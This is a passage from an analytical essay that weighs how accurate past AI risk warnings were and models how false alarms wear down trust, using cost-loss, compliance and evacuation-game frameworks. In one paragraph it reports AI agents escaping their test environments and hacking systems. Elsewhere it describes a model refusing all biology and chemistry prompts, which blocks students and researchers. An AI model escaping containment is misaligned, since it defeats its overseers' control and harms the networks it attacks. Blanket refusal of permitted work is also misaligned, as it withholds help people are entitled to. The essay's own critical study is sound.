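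The GPT-2 warning therefore identified real dangers but overstated how soon this kind of system would cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Nobody can score the warning strictly, because OpenAI specified no deadline or level of harm.

Clark attributes the error partly to OpenAI having imagined what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, although few organisations had comparable skill and money. Misuse became common only when companies made the technology very easy to use. Apart from a study of synthetic news articles, OpenAI had also done too few experiments to support its list. Clark suspects that withholding the model encouraged people to replicate it to prove OpenAI wrong. He concluded that people who forecast AI risks are poor at predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms, and he became more sceptical of strict regulation based on such forecasts.

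### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In 2024, when almost half the world's population could vote in elections, many experts warned of a flood of deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video made with AI). According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms* (2026), the US presidential vote was supposed to be the "first AI election". The election dates gave these warnings a deadline, but in their general form they had no stated probability, and no threshold for how many fakes would count as a flood or how many votes the fakes would have to change.

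Some serious fakes did appear, including phone calls to New Hampshire voters that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. But by December, Carrier Management (2024) reported, misinformation experts thought that AI content had not significantly swayed public opinion and that the best-known fakes had been quickly debunked. The economist Guriev (2024) likewise wrote that the worst predictions "were not borne out".

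Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published the most widely quoted figure. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) reports that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checking partners identified during major election periods. The figure covers only what fact-checkers examined on one company's services, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. It also does not measure whether anyone changed their vote. Meta had a commercial interest in reporting that its safeguards had worked.

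Earlier that year Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had argued that people shouldn't worry so much because they had not yet seen many political deepfakes. *Meta's Nick Clegg Downplaying AI Election Fears*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, compared this with complacency at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A small number of cases isn't very reassuring if the number may be growing exponentially.

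Precautions may also have reduced the harm. Within days of the New Hampshire calls, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in automated calls. Poynter (2024) adds that sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, many of which required labels on synthetic media. Researchers could test whether the laws helped by comparing states with and without them, but this would be difficult because the same videos circulate nationwide.

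People repeated the warning before the US midterm elections of November 2026, and this time AI content was plentiful. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI, worth more than $137 million. Its figure for the 2024 election cycle was $50,000. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the project thinks the new total is almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. The older figure may be too low for the same reason, but missed advertisements are unlikely to explain a more than 2,700-fold increase.

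Campaigns and political organisations paid for these advertisements, and only about a quarter disclosed the use of AI, according to *When Seeing Isn’t Believing*, a Jewish Exponent editorial published just after the vote. One advertisement falsely showed a congressional candidate in Wisconsin making contemptuous remarks about voters.

AI companies' safeguards were also patchy. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* on tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

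The prediction that AI fakes would become common in American campaigns came true about two years late. Advertising budgets can't show whether the fakes swung any election, since campaigns often waste money. To find out, researchers would have to compare the votes of similar people who did and did not see a particular fake. They would also need to look for a harm that the editorial mentions and a count of fakes would miss, which is that politicians can now dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated.

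### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He gave no percentage, but "obvious" suggests he was close to certain.

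Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

This response combines two defences. The first, which narrows the original claim, has some merit, because software can become very good at reading scans without being able to do the rest of a radiologist's job, such as discussing a difficult case with a surgeon. But Hinton's audience heard career advice, which made sense only if AI would replace most of the job. That advice could have been wrong even if his forecast about images was right, because hospitals may order more scans if AI makes them cheaper to read, and so need as many radiologists as before.

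Tetlock heard the second defence, that only the timing was wrong, from many political experts. A reviewer could accept it as a new forecast if Hinton added a date and said which kinds of scan he meant.

The advice would also have been hard to reverse. A specialist takes many years to train, so a country that had closed its radiology courses in 2016 could not have made up the shortage quickly after noticing the mistake. In the cost-loss model, C would have been very high. A less drastic recommendation, such as teaching radiology students to work with AI, would have been useful whether or not the forecast came true.

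### Help for novices with biological weapons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI might supply the knowledge that most people lack and would need to carry out a large biological attack. He described a "substantial risk" that systems would be able to do so within two to three years. He did not put a number on "substantial", but the timeframe makes his warning easier to assess than OpenAI's in 2019.

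A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested part of this concern. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models available in mid-2025 and some without. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main measure.

That is good evidence against the claim that those models turned novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it, and that a trial divides 153 people into two roughly equal groups. Even though AI doubles the success rate, the difference would be statistically significant in less than half of such trials. A larger trial could distinguish a small benefit from none.

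Amodei's warning also ran until July 2026, and companies released several stronger models after the ones in the trial, so it remains unresolved for those models. The absence of an attack does not settle it either, because very few people want to attempt one and developers have added safeguards.

Anthropic did not relax its precautions after the trial. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the company's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, does not respond to prompts about biology or chemistry. If the restriction is that broad, it also affects students and medical researchers. A new trial with current models would help show whether the restriction is justified.

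### Notices that a model may be dangerous

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety policy. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but restricted the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers.

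The August notice was correct by OpenAI's own definition, but OpenAI also decided whether its model met that definition, so the confirmation would be more convincing if outsiders repeated the tests. "Cannot rule out" is also compatible with almost any probability. A customer deciding how urgently to repair a computer network would respond differently to a probability of 2% than to one of 60%. OpenAI could have given a range, even a wide one.

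Anthropic had issued a similar warning in April, when it refused to release its model Mythos to the public because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses. It gave a small group of organisations access for security testing. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes Mythos as the first system since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged too dangerous to release. Security experts agreed that the model's abilities mattered, but some doubted the most alarming claims. Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that some early independent tests made Mythos look more like a slightly improved version of an existing model.

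In June Anthropic released two updated models that differ only in their restrictions. Claude Mythos 5 has the full capabilities, while Claude Fable 5 is for general use and doesn't answer prompts about security and some other subjects.

A developer could have at least three reasons for lifting such a notice or the restrictions that came with it:

| Reason | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
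| The model lacks the dangerous capability | Skilled testers repeatedly fail to produce it | None of these cases |
| Safeguards block the dangerous uses | Outside testers cannot get round the safeguards | Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic |
| The restriction no longer prevents much harm | Others offer the same capability, or defenders have fixed the weaknesses | GPT-2, in part |

Only the first reason amounts to withdrawing the warning. With the other two, the developer still believes the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but no longer sees a need to withhold it from everyone. If the developer doesn't say which reason applies, the public will tend to assume that a released model was never dangerous.

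The first reason, that the model lacks the capability, is the hardest to establish. If a model with the capability would succeed in at least 5% of attempts, the chance that it would fail 59 independent attempts in a row is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If it would succeed only 1% of the time, testers need 299 failures for the same confidence. Both figures assume that the testers are as skilful as a real attacker. People often find better ways to use a model months after its release, so a developer should repeat the tests instead of treating one negative result as permanent.

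OpenAI handled this part of the GPT-2 warning fairly well. It promised a review in six months, and in May it listed the factors behind its decision, including how easily others could replicate the model. In August it said it planned to release the full version within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. Readers therefore knew roughly what would end or prolong the restriction. A developer could do the same for a "cannot rule out" notice by naming the tests that would settle the question, who will run them and when it will publish the results.

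### Warnings that came true

AI safety researchers have warned for many years that a capable system might pursue its task in ways nobody had authorised. In the summer of 2026 this happened on a large scale with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Political Wire quotes *The Atlantic*'s description of "swarms of autonomous AI agents" that left their testing environments and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks.

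These incidents count as a hit for the general warning. This matters because sceptics could previously dismiss the behaviour as speculation or as something that happened only in artificial tests. But most versions of the warning gave no date or probability, so the incidents are little evidence of how well calibrated anyone was. They also don't confirm the further prediction that people will permanently lose control of AI, because that would also require systems that can resist every attempt to stop them.

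The verdict on a warning can depend heavily on when it is reviewed. Someone assessing deepfakes in December 2024 had good reason to call the warning exaggerated, but someone looking at American campaign advertisements two years later would find that much of it had come true. Similarly, the prediction about fake news articles written by AI had failed as of November 2019, but in 2026 there was a documented foreign operation that used them. An assessment at the original deadline is still necessary, because otherwise forecasters could defend any warning by saying that it may yet come true. A second assessment a few years later can show whether the forecaster misjudged the danger or only how soon it would arrive.

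### Forecasts that expected too little

Forecasters have also underestimated AI. When OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, many readers thought it absurd to train a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderately better test scores. According to the essayist Gwern, the consensus was that the paper was disappointing. Half a year later, GPT-3's writing had been impressing people for months and the paper had won an award. Gwern is not neutral, because he had argued early on that larger models would keep improving, but his account of the change in opinion is consistent with what the industry did next.

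In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) judged that he had got nearly everything right. One exception was that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, earlier than the mid-2024 date he had predicted. The podcast carries the essays of the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027* and was introducing it in that episode, so a reviewer with no connection to Kokotajlo should repeat the grading. More recently, the August 2026 model from Kokotajlo's group seems to have underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research.

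People rarely hold these errors against the forecasters who made them. A researcher who dismissed GPT-3 in 2020 in effect gave an all-clear, but did not face the ridicule that follows a false alarm. Someone comparing people who warn about AI with people who reassure the public should therefore score both groups, because counting only false alarms will always favour those who never warn.

### The charge of crying wolf

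Officials have used disappointing AI progress to dismiss warnings. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mixed reception, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that no company's model was improving itself and leaving the others behind. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea that human-level AI was imminent had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong.

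One model release could reasonably make people less confident in the fastest forecasts, but it could not prove them wrong. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, did not have AI taking over coding until early 2027, so Sacks and Krishnan judged the forecast before its deadline.

The charge returned in 2026, with more emphasis on money. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a routine of "scare, hype, release". OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019 and released it nine months later. Anthropic said the same of Mythos in April 2026, held meetings in Washington as its valuation rose, and sold a version to the public two months later. Marcus notes that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement, later moved to Anthropic.

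The critics' case is strongest when it concerns evidence as well as motives. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and usually controls the tests that could show whether the description is accurate. Newport therefore proposes almost entirely discounting AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, summarises the suspicion by comparing the company to a boy who cries wolf while trying to sell shares.

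Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this kind of warning "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. He suspects companies of wanting regulation that would burden their rivals, and argues that talk of extinction distracts people from everyday harms such as biased systems and the use of copyrighted work without permission. He also complains that journalists repeat estimates, such as an Anthropic researcher's 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years, without asking for evidence. (Nobody has validated a method for producing such figures.)

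Jones weakens his case by mixing failed promises with failed warnings. His examples include Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Elon Musk's forecast of people on Mars. These give readers reason to distrust technology executives in general, but neither was a warning. Jones accepts that AI could help to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and calls those risks serious. He objects to exaggeration because it makes them harder to take seriously.

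Hendershott (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, blames other fields for much of the public's disbelief in AI warnings. She argues that the pandemic, warnings about climate change and earlier panics over technology have left people unwilling to believe anyone who predicts a catastrophe, even if the danger from AI is real. Her example is her house on the ocean shore, which is still standing decades after she heard that the sea would take it. She adds that her flood insurance has become much more expensive. Insurers evidently see a significant risk, so the house's survival does not show that its loss was never likely.

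### Replies to the critics

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that a useful warning has to come before the danger. He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take an untested drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was right to be cautious each time, because the drug had to become toxic at some dose and nobody knew which.

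Alexander also argues that failed low-probability warnings are weak evidence against the theory behind them. Suppose a theory that implies a 2% risk of disaster at each step starts out as likely as one that implies no risk. Three safe steps cut its probability only from 50% to 48.5%. With a 50% risk per step, they would cut it to 11%. The argument therefore protects cautious forecasters much better than confident ones, as Alexander acknowledges. Someone who announces before every election that the winner will certainly become a dictator should quickly lose credibility.

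Alexander also limits the argument to dangers that grow. An old person's risk of dying rises each year, and a drug becomes more toxic as the dose increases, but the risk of dictatorship doesn't automatically rise with each election. He counts AI among the growing dangers because he would be surprised if it never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists.

When a danger is growing, the next step can be riskier than the first even after several warnings have failed. If the fatal dose is equally likely to be any of ten steps, the first step carries a 10% risk. After three safe steps, and three failed warnings, seven possibilities remain, so the fourth step carries a risk of one in seven, or about 14%.

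Critics can fairly reply that nobody knows how many steps there are. Suppose the scale is equally likely to have 10 steps or 100. Three safe steps make the longer scale more plausible, so the risk at the next step rises only from 5.5% to 6.6%. Safe releases should make people expect the danger later, even though they don't make the next release safer. Alexander's argument also doesn't show how bad the eventual danger will be. It is much stronger for AI that can hack important systems, which now exists, than for AI that causes human extinction.

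Another reply is that very few people have made a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that has since failed. Katja Grace knew of nobody who had cried wolf over an earlier GPT model. Around the end of 2024, a writer worried about AI risk asked Twitter users for examples and received none that were both specific and disproved. The search was informal. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them probably shared the writer's views, and the writer decided which examples counted.

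Many of the supposedly failed predictions were proposals for regulation. Someone who wants developers to test every model above a certain size has not predicted that the next such model will cause a disaster. But recommending an expensive precaution does imply that the probability of disaster is above some minimum. In 2023 the non-profit The Future Society proposed strict requirements for a class of models that included some already in public use. The writer accepted that such proposals had made warnings about AI look less credible, even though they were not predictions.

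Some warnings have not failed yet because their deadlines are far off. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can count that forecast as wrong until 2043. The long window is a fair defence, but it also means the forecast earns no credit in the meantime. The writer who searched for failed predictions offered a more useful test, accepting that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared within about ten years.

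A commercial motive plausibly explains a company's warning about its own model. It is a poor explanation for the warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who gave up his job at Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI could kill everyone. Companies can also profit from reassurance, as Meta could when it reported that deepfakes had done little damage. A commercial interest is therefore a reason to demand independent tests of both alarming and reassuring claims.

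Accusations of hype began before there was any record of failed AI warnings. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics within a day of the GPT-2 announcement, including the claim that OpenAI was only seeking publicity. Those critics cannot have been responding to years of false alarms from OpenAI. Some later distrust may also come from suspicion of the companies, and more accurate forecasts would not remove that suspicion.

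### Whether trust has fallen

Jones writes that the public increasingly doesn't know what to believe, and Hendershott writes that people no longer trust those who warn them. Neither measures this loss of trust. Jones also cites a finding that 89% of the public supports regulating AI, which suggests false alarms have not made people indifferent to AI's risks. However, someone can want regulation because they distrust AI companies, without believing any particular warning.

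President Trump's attitude is no clearer as evidence. Hendershott reports that Trump dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as part of a scam. Failed predictions may have made it easier for him to dismiss the warnings, but he could also have political and economic reasons for opposing limits on AI.

People worried about AI risk anticipated a loss of trust as early as 2023, when warnings of extinction first received wide publicity. Some feared that if dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the warnings would look silly by about 2028, just as the risk was becoming serious. Others replied that AI would keep advancing so visibly that few people would think the concern foolish. So far, the events of 2026 support the second view, at least about the pace of progress, but they do not show whether the public credits those who gave the warnings.

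Pollsters could test the critics' explanations by asking about each source separately. If Marcus is right, people who know about the GPT-2 and Mythos releases should be less inclined than others to believe AI companies, but not necessarily less inclined to believe academics. If Hendershott is right, distrust should extend to every source and be just as common among people who have never heard of a failed AI warning. Pollsters would need to ask the same questions before and after a prominent warning failed, because a single survey wouldn't show whether people had lost trust or never had any.

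## Deciding when to warn if false alarms cost trust

A forecaster usually has to decide whether to warn without knowing how much a false alarm would reduce trust. The basic cost-loss rule leaves out this effect because it assumes people respond the same way to every warning, however many earlier ones were false.

### Comparing two thresholds

Suppose a service expects ten dangerous events over several years and can choose between two warning thresholds:

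| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a warning | 9 | 7 |
| Missed events | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 31 | 7 |
| False alarm ratio | 78% | 50% |

If 80% of people respond to each warning, the low threshold gives as much protection as a full response to 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 events, and the high threshold as much as a full response to 7 × 0.8 = 5.6. The low threshold gives less protection than the high one if its extra false alarms cut the response to its warnings below 5.6/9, or about 62%.

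The tornado studies differ on whether the response would fall that far. If the survey results from Trainor and colleagues applied here, the higher false alarm ratio would reduce an 80% response to about 70% for protective action of any kind, and to about 51% for taking shelter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no effect, which would leave the response at 80%. The low threshold is therefore better if the response is 70% or 80%, but worse if it falls to 51%.

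The comparison also leaves out the cost of responding, and people would receive 40 warnings under the low threshold but only 14 under the high one. If each response costs 5% of the loss it could prevent, at least 72% of people must respond for the low threshold to match the high one, up from 62%. If each costs more than about 8%, the high threshold is better even when 80% of people respond to warnings under either threshold.

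### An audience that dislikes false alarms

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added people's dislike of false alarms to the cost-loss model. They call the chance that someone acts on a warning the compliance rate, q. If the event has probability p, the expected cost is

p × L without a warning, and

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L with one.

If q is fixed, the best threshold is still C/L, because people who ignore the warning lose the same amount either way. The answer changes if people comply less when the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. In the simplest version, q equals the warning threshold, p_w, so 10% of people comply if the threshold is 10% and 60% comply if it is 60%. Roulston and Smith also assume that the forecasts are calibrated and that every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. The average cost, as a share of L, is then

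J = ½ + qc(1 − p_w) − q(1 − p_w²)/2,

where c is C/L. The ½ is the cost if nobody ever responds, the next term adds the cost of responding, and the last subtracts the losses that people avoid. With q = p_w, the cost is lowest at

p_w = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3.

The probability threshold for issuing a warning is about 58% when responding costs almost nothing. For a cost-loss ratio of 10%, it is 59%, far above the usual 10%.

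But raising the threshold only partly offsets the harm from lost trust. At a cost-loss ratio of 10%, raising it from 10% to 59% lowers the average cost from 0.46 to 0.33, whereas the cost would be about 0.10 if everyone complied at the 10% threshold. Persuading people to accept false alarms would therefore help much more than issuing fewer of them.

The UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather at the time. That looks too high under the basic rule, since severe weather usually does far more damage than precautions cost. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

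They then tried a more general version, q = p_w^λ, in which a larger λ means less tolerance of false alarms. They also made high probabilities less common than low ones, as they are in real forecasts of severe weather. Raising the threshold helped most when people were only slightly intolerant of false alarms and high probabilities were fairly common. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and λ of about 0.2, the best threshold was about 30%. Using it instead of 1% raised compliance from 40% to 79% and cut the average cost by more than half.

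A 60% warning threshold could be the best choice for rare events when people are very intolerant of false alarms, but it saved less than 5%. Forecasters seldom give a rare event a 60% probability, and when λ is 3, only 22% of people comply even then. This weakens the case for raising the warning threshold to protect trust when disasters are rare, including any caused by AI.

Nobody had measured λ, and Roulston and Smith say the link between compliance and the threshold is poorly understood. They recommend that forecasters publish only probabilities unless they are willing to state and defend their assumptions about the audience. This approach suits a power company with its own analysts better than a family that has to decide in the middle of the night.

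### Trust that rises and falls

People don't usually know a service's threshold, but they do see its successes and failures. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of river levels in a community whose trust depends on them. Trust, T, runs from 0 to 1 and changes as follows:

| Outcome | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|
| Hit | T + τ_TP |
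| Missed event | T − τ_FN |
| False alarm | T − τ_FP |
| All clear | T |

In most of the simulations, each step (τ) was 0.1. Trust combines with the community's memory of past floods to give its preparedness:

preparedness = γ × memory + (1 − γ) × trust.

Sawada and colleagues set γ at 0.5, which gives the two equal weight. Memory rises after a damaging flood and then fades by half about every 25 years. After a correct warning, preparedness reduces the damage:

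damage with a warning = damage without one × 0.2^preparedness.

Full preparedness prevents 80% of the damage, and a preparedness of 0.5 prevents about 55%. A missed flood has opposite effects on preparedness because it refreshes people's memory of flooding but lowers their trust in warnings.

In one simulation, a run of false alarms over about ten years reduced trust. The service correctly warned of a severe flood 12 years later, but the flood did more damage than in a version of the model that left out trust. Sawada and colleagues call this extra damage an "implicit cost" of false alarms. Because of it, very low warning thresholds were harmful even when responding to a warning cost nothing.

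Trust mattered more in communities with high levees. Floods were rare there, so people forgot them and the service had few chances to earn trust by correctly warning of one. People have no memory of an AI catastrophe either, so how well they prepare for one may depend heavily on whether they trust those who warn them.

The best threshold for issuing a warning rose when a false alarm damaged trust eight times as much as a missed event did, and fell when the reverse was true. The difference was larger when forecasts were accurate. Sawada and colleagues conclude that forecasters should first improve their accuracy, then adjust the threshold to account for trust.

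However, equal steps of 0.1 cannot describe American tornado warnings. With three false alarms for every hit, trust would sink to zero and stay near it, yet many people still respond to the warnings. In this model, a false alarm must therefore lower trust by less than a third of the amount that a hit raises it. A real service would need to measure the steps before using the model to choose a threshold.

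A forecaster can add the implicit cost to the cost-loss rule directly. Let r be the share of people who respond, K the future loss caused by the trust that a false alarm destroys, and M the same for a missed event. Warning is the better choice when

r(pL − C) + pM > (1 − p)K,

which is the same as

p > (rC + K) / (rL + K + M).

If C is 5, L is 100 and r is 80%, the warning threshold is 5% when trust doesn't matter. It rises to 16% if a false alarm causes a future loss of 10. If a missed event also causes a future loss of 40, the threshold falls to 11%. A forecaster who counts the trust lost through false alarms but not through missed events will therefore warn too rarely.

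### The evacuation game

People may also distrust a warning because of what they know about the forecaster's motives, even if they have never experienced a false alarm. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models this as a game between an authority and a person who may have to evacuate. The authority sees a signal, such as a smoke detector reading, and decides whether to order an evacuation. The person sees only the order, but knows how accurate the signal is and what the authority stands to gain or lose.

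Suppose there is a 10% chance of a real threat and the detector is right 80% of the time. The chance of a threat is then 31% after an alarming signal and 2.7% after a reassuring one. A resident who stays during a real threat loses 100, and one who leaves loses 20, so the resident wants to leave only if the chance of a threat is at least 20%. The authority also counts a loss of 100 if the resident stays during a real threat, but it counts a loss of only 1 for the resident's trip and 1 for giving the order, so it would like an obedient resident to leave at any chance above 2%.

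The authority therefore wants an evacuation even after a reassuring signal. Residents would ignore an evacuation order that was always given, because it would carry no information. They would all leave if the authority gave the order only after alarming signals, but it would then be tempted to give the order after some reassuring signals too. In equilibrium, the authority also gives the order after 22% of reassuring signals, and residents obey 59% of the time.

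Rigos and colleagues find two ways to remove this cry-wolf effect, which have the following results in the example:

| | How often the authority gives the order | Residents who obey | Share of real threats that residents escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 42% | 59% | 50% |
| Detector is right 90% of the time | 18% | 100% | 90% |
| Giving the order costs 2 instead of 1 | 26% | 100% | 80% |

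With a better detector, a reassuring signal leaves a risk of only 1.2%, so the authority no longer wants to give the order. Raising the cost of the order has the same effect, because the authority then gives it only if the risk is at least 3%. Rigos and colleagues prefer the better detector and call the extra cost "wasteful", since it applies to justified orders too. A cost above about 30 would be worse, because the authority would stay silent even after an alarming signal.

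A reader's reply to Katja Grace's essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* describes the same conflict. If a wolf attack would harm a shepherd a hundred times as much as giving a warning, the shepherd may be right to raise a twentieth false alarm. The neighbours may still be right to stay at home if an attack would harm them only ten times as much as responding.

Real people know much less about each other's costs than the game's players do, and Rigos and colleagues have not tested the game on real evacuations. But the game could explain why critics took less than a day after the GPT-2 announcement to accuse OpenAI of seeking publicity, before the company had any record of false alarms.

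### Who pays for a false AI warning

The issuers of AI warnings differ in what they pay for a false alarm and in how much of the audience's cost they share:

| Issuer | What a false alarm may cost it | What it may gain by warning | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lost sales, if it withholds the model | Publicity, or rules that burden its rivals | Customers and rival companies |
| Campaign group | Credibility with officials and journalists | Attention and donations | Companies and users who face delays |
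| Government | Money and political support | Less blame if the harm occurs | Taxpayers and regulated companies |
| Independent forecaster | Reputation | Attention, or credit for a hit | People who prepare |

A developer that withholds a profitable model gives stronger evidence of concern than one that announces a danger while selling the product, because withholding the model means giving up revenue. This evidence is imperfect, since a short delay can also create publicity. But developers may have an even stronger reason to stay silent, because a warning can delay their revenue, while most of the harm from an event they didn't warn about would fall on other people.

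Campaign groups resemble the authority in the example, because other people bear most of the burden of the precautions they recommend. If the public judges the groups all together, a group that raises a false alarm keeps the attention it attracts but shares the loss of trust with the others. Each group then has a reason to warn more often than is good for the groups as a whole.

Governments pay some of the cost of a response and can be blamed for both false alarms and missed events. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models a public agency that has to balance getting the right response now against keeping its reputation for later warnings. One advantage governments have over other issuers is that they can sometimes order a company to act even if it doesn't believe the warning.

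Independent forecasters may be penalised too heavily for false alarms. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including samples of AI researchers, local policymakers and legal experts. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources. They were more reluctant when they would be the only person warning or when the risk was speculative.

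Raising the cost of every warning could therefore restrain a company that uses warnings as advertising, but it could also silence a researcher with weak but important evidence. Penalising only poorly supported warnings would be better. In the evacuation example, adding a cost of 1 only to orders given after a reassuring signal works as well as doubling the cost of every order. This requires someone other than the authority to be able to see the signal.

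### Ways to warn earlier

Graded levels let a forecaster recommend cheap precautions at a low probability and expensive ones at a higher probability. In the example with ten events, the service could issue a watch at the low threshold and a warning at the high one. If 80% of people respond to the warnings for seven events and 50% act on the watches for two more, the graded system achieves the equivalent of a full response to 7 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 6.6 events, compared with 5.6 for the high threshold alone. It does better unless the 26 extra watches reduce the response to warnings below about 66%. This generously assumes that the cheap precautions work as well as the expensive ones. Each level also needs its own recommended action, or people may confuse a high probability with severe harm.

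Probabilities let people with different costs choose their own thresholds. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared them with plain advice in a game of 100 rounds. In one version, students could pay 75 tokens in each round to avoid a possible loss of 100. These are the shares of decisions that matched the better choice:

| What students saw | When paying was better | When taking the risk was better |
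|---|---|---|
| Probability | 88% | 81% |
| Advice | 62% | 86% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Forecasts that had turned out wrong made students less likely to pay for protection when they should, especially if the forecasts gave advice without a probability. In another version, protection cost only 25, so students normally bought it. When it was safe not to buy it, students made the right decision 94% of the time with a probability and 68% with advice, so probabilities may also help people to believe an all-clear. However, the average chance of a loss was 50%, and people may respond quite differently to a 2% chance.

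In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Spartz, 2022), a boy tells villagers there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and they call him an alarmist when they find none. The story isn't evidence, but headlines about AI can easily leave out a probability in the same way.

If a warning has an expiry date, the forecaster doesn't have to retract it when nothing happens, as was the case when Japan's week-long earthquake advisory ended. Expiry dates work less well for notices about AI capabilities, because a model doesn't become safer when a notice expires. A developer should therefore set a date for resolving its uncertainty, such as a deadline for the tests, and say beforehand what will happen if they are not finished by then.

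Setting a review date and naming a reviewer addresses the problem of motives. The reviewer can check whether the evidence justified the warning when the developer issued it, which penalises exaggeration without punishing every false alarm. The review also gives the public an explanation of any false alarm. None of the experiments here tested a named reviewer, and a reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays may not convince anyone.

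### Testing the methods on a capability notice

When OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, customers could not tell how likely it was. An invented developer might combine all four methods like this:

> **Level 2 of 3: prepare.** This notice was issued on 3 March and expires on 14 April. We think there is a 15–30% chance that our unreleased model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. Other developers may have similar models within months, so we advise companies to install overdue security updates this week. We do not advise them to disconnect any systems. We will move to level 3 if the model breaks into any of our ten test networks. Dr Maya Lind of the Northfield Testing Institute has full access to our evidence and will publish her review on 14 April. If the tests are unfinished, we will extend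 this notice once, for four weeks, and explain why.

The probability is that the model has the capability, not that someone will attack a particular company. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has it, and a 10% chance that someone would then use a similar model against the company, its risk of such an attack is 2%. That justifies an update costing 1% of the possible loss, but not a shutdown costing 30%. A fuller notice would also estimate the chance of an attack, since most companies can't do so themselves.

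If the model breaks into a test network, the developer moves to level 3, and companies that followed the advice have already installed their updates. If the model fails every test, the notice is a false alarm. The developer should expect this 70 to 85% of the time, and Dr Lind can still find that the 15–30% estimate was reasonable on 3 March. Companies also keep the benefit of the updates, so they have little reason to resent the false alarm.

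Inconclusive tests are harder to handle. The developer can extend the notice only once, and may still not know the answer after the extra four weeks. It should then issue a new notice with a new probability and count the old one as unresolved. Doing this for every model risks causing alert fatigue. Attackers could also learn from the notice what to try, so the developer may have to give the technical details only to defenders.

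### When concern for credibility silences a warning

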